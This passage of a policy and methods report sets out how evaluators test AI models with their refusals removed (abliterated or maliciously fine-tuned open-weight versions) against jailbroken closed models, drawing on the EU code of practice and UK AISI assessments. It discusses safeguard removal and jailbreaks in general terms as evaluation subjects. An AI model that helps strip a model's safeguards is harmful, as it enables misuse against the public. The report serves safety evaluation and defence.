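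Even with equal budgets, the results don't mean quite the same thing, because a jailbreak may stop working while a modification lasts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, similarly argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but that doing so is far cheaper and is irreversible when the weights are public.

Results for closed models also go out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER rose by 28 points within weeks, so an evaluator should record the date of each closed-model test and repeat the test now and then.

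With the provider's help, an evaluator can instead test a closed model with some or all of its safeguards turned off, as UK AISI and CAISI did with the American models in their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3.

Testing a closed model with its safeguards switched off is a good way to compare what models are able to do, but it exaggerates what an attacker can get from the closed model, because outsiders can't switch those safeguards off. If B complied with 95% of requests without its safeguards, it would score 0.76, well above A's 0.425, though outsiders might never get close to that. The evaluator should label such a figure as the model's ceiling and report it separately from the jailbreak results.

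### Official rules and guidance

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed provisions. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's page *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text. Developers can follow the voluntary code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the institute's overview, they may also show compliance by other means, and the Commission has been able to enforce the obligations since 2 August 2026.

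Developers who sign the code commit to drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and the code lists fine-tuning as one method. On a plain reading, a developer that publishes its weights can't meet this commitment by testing only the version that refuses harmful requests. Developers who sign also commit to testing their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks. They must give outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe.

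Each signatory also sends a report on its model to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The report must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. This is close to reporting the original and modified versions in separate columns, but the commitment is to inform the AI Office, so the public may never see it.

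The code applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The drafters assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. The most frequently modified models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the code probably doesn't cover most of them. It also doesn't specify how independent benchmarks should rank models. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the European Commission's AI Office, works on applying the code consistently and might be a sensible place to agree on a standard removal test.

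CAISI and the UK's AISI have influenced practice mostly by example, through assessments like the one of Kimi K3. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats the discovery of new ways around safeguards as a reason to retest a model. The automated removal tool that appeared in late 2025 seems to qualify. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that an international network of measurement bodies had met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice.

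Two international documents summarise expert opinion but set no rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. This distinction supports reporting results for ordinary and determined users separately. However, the distinction gives too much weight to skill, because people can now download or rent a model that someone else has modified. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature.

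*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must analyze the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, so testing only the original release is not enough.

### Choosing a version and checking what it is

These documents leave most of the practical decisions to the evaluator, who should write down a rule for choosing versions before testing any. For each original model, the evaluator could take the modified version with the most downloads in the past month, counting downloads of its repackaged copies. A rule like this prevents anyone from choosing a version because its result is striking.

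An evaluator who wants to know how much harmful help determined users could get will want to find the most compliant version of each model, which means testing several. The evaluator should test the same number for every original model, because the highest of ten results tends to be higher than the highest of two, even if the versions are equally compliant on average. Otherwise, a popular model with many modified versions would look worse just because more of them were tested.

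An uploader can replace the files in a repository, so the repository's name doesn't identify what the evaluator tested. The evaluator should keep its own copy in restricted storage and record the date, the revision and a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. It should also record the template that formats the requests, since Fafuła had to discard a model's results because of an outdated one. If the modified version is a quantized copy, the evaluator should test the original at the same precision.

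Developers' own tests need the same care. Wallace and colleagues ran their experiments on a nearly finished GPT-oss, and they warn that their numbers aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card, which reports on the released version.

The uploader may also misstate which original model a version came from. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models were trained independently, and checking one suspected pair takes little compute. These tests work less well for merged models, which have several parent models, and for models whose makers hide their origins. Watermarks, identifying marks that a developer builds into a model, are less dependable because common changes such as fine-tuning and quantization can make them undetectable.

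After confirming a modified version's parent model, the evaluator should also give both models a harmless test of scientific knowledge, because whoever modified it may have done more than remove the refusals. If the modified version does clearly better, somebody has probably trained it on extra material. The comparison on harmful requests would still describe a model that people can download, but the evaluator couldn't attribute all of the difference to removing refusals.

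An evaluator needs to test a modified version on questions it was not trained on. OpenAI, for instance, trained its worst-case copy of GPT-oss partly on the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so a high WMDP score for that copy would show little about how well it could answer new questions.

### Reporting uncertainty

Every rate needs a margin of error. With 200 requests, a compliance rate of 85% has a margin of about 5 points either way, and a rate of 60% has a margin of about 7. In the worked example, the modified version of A scored 0.425 and B scored 0.48 after equal effort. The difference of 0.055 is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 0.06 even if both accuracy figures are exactly right, so an evaluator with 200 requests couldn't confidently say that the order had reversed.

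Sending each request ten times shows how much a model's answers vary, but doesn't make up for having too few different requests.

The Kimi K3 assessment handles uncertainty well. UK AISI and CAISI put 95% confidence intervals on their charts. They gave Kimi K3's overall hacking score a wider interval than other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

The language model that grades the answers also needs to be checked on modified versions, because it may agree with people about the original model's answers but grade the modified version's less accurately. People should label a sample of answers from both the original and the modified version.

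### Storing and publishing the results

A modified version that works as intended will produce hazardous answers, so the evaluator should keep the answers in restricted storage, limit who can read them and publish only the rates at which models answered. If the questions about biology are very specific, the evaluator may need to withhold them as well.

Someone outside the evaluator's team still has to be able to check the grading. Under the EU code, signatories give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. A government institute could check an independent evaluator's results in the same way.

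A public list of modified versions ranked by compliance would help people find the most dangerous one. The evaluator can use code names instead, or give only the range of results for each original model. It also shouldn't publish checksums, because model-sharing sites can display them and a reader could use one to find the file. Withholding these details makes the test harder to repeat, but the evaluator could share them with vetted researchers and the site that hosts the model.

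An evaluator that makes its own modified versions also has to protect their weights, because a leak could add a well-made version to those already publicly available.

Legal risk may discourage some evaluators. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and some restrict tests of their safeguards. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they give access to, as long as the evaluators meet conditions on security and disclosure.

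### Is it fair to developers?

A developer could reasonably object that it shouldn't be blamed for changes that strangers make to its model. Putting original and modified versions in separate columns addresses much of this objection, especially if the evaluator says who made each modified version. The original's column then describes the developer's work, and the other describes what people can obtain. Legal responsibility can also be divided. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists product liability for companies that deploy modified models as one response to the removal of safeguards.

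The developer still bears some responsibility. It chose to publish the weights, knowing that others could remove the refusals, and it decided how much dangerous knowledge to leave in the model. The EU code counts a model's release strategy and its vulnerability to safeguard removal as possible sources of risk.

Another complaint is that testing modified versions penalises openness. The complaint is justified when an evaluator removes the refusals from open-weight models but sends closed models only plain requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open-weight models would not address the wider problem, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards wherever a provider allows it. This is a good reason to test closed models' fine-tuning services too, but it doesn't show that open and closed models are equally exposed, since a provider can monitor its fine-tuning service and shut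 it down.

A poor result for a modified version alone isn't an argument against publishing weights, because these tests measure potential harm, not the benefits of open models, such as privacy and independent research. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a 2024 report in which the US telecommunications agency NTIA found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. NTIA also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as their abilities grow. Testing modified versions would be part of that monitoring.

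Once an evaluator removes their refusals, open-weight models are largely alike in how readily they comply with harmful requests, at least among the larger models that FAR.AI abliterated. Nearly identical compliance scores don't help anyone choose between models.

The models still differ in how much they know, how much effort it takes to remove their refusals and how they behave as released. Publishing those results as well would give developers better incentives. If evaluators scored models only after removing refusals, a developer would gain nothing by training its model to refuse, although refusals protect ordinary users. A developer could do well with superficial safeguards if evaluators scored only the original release, a danger that Casper and colleagues see in current testing. With both scores, a developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data would get credit for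 it even after someone removes the refusals.
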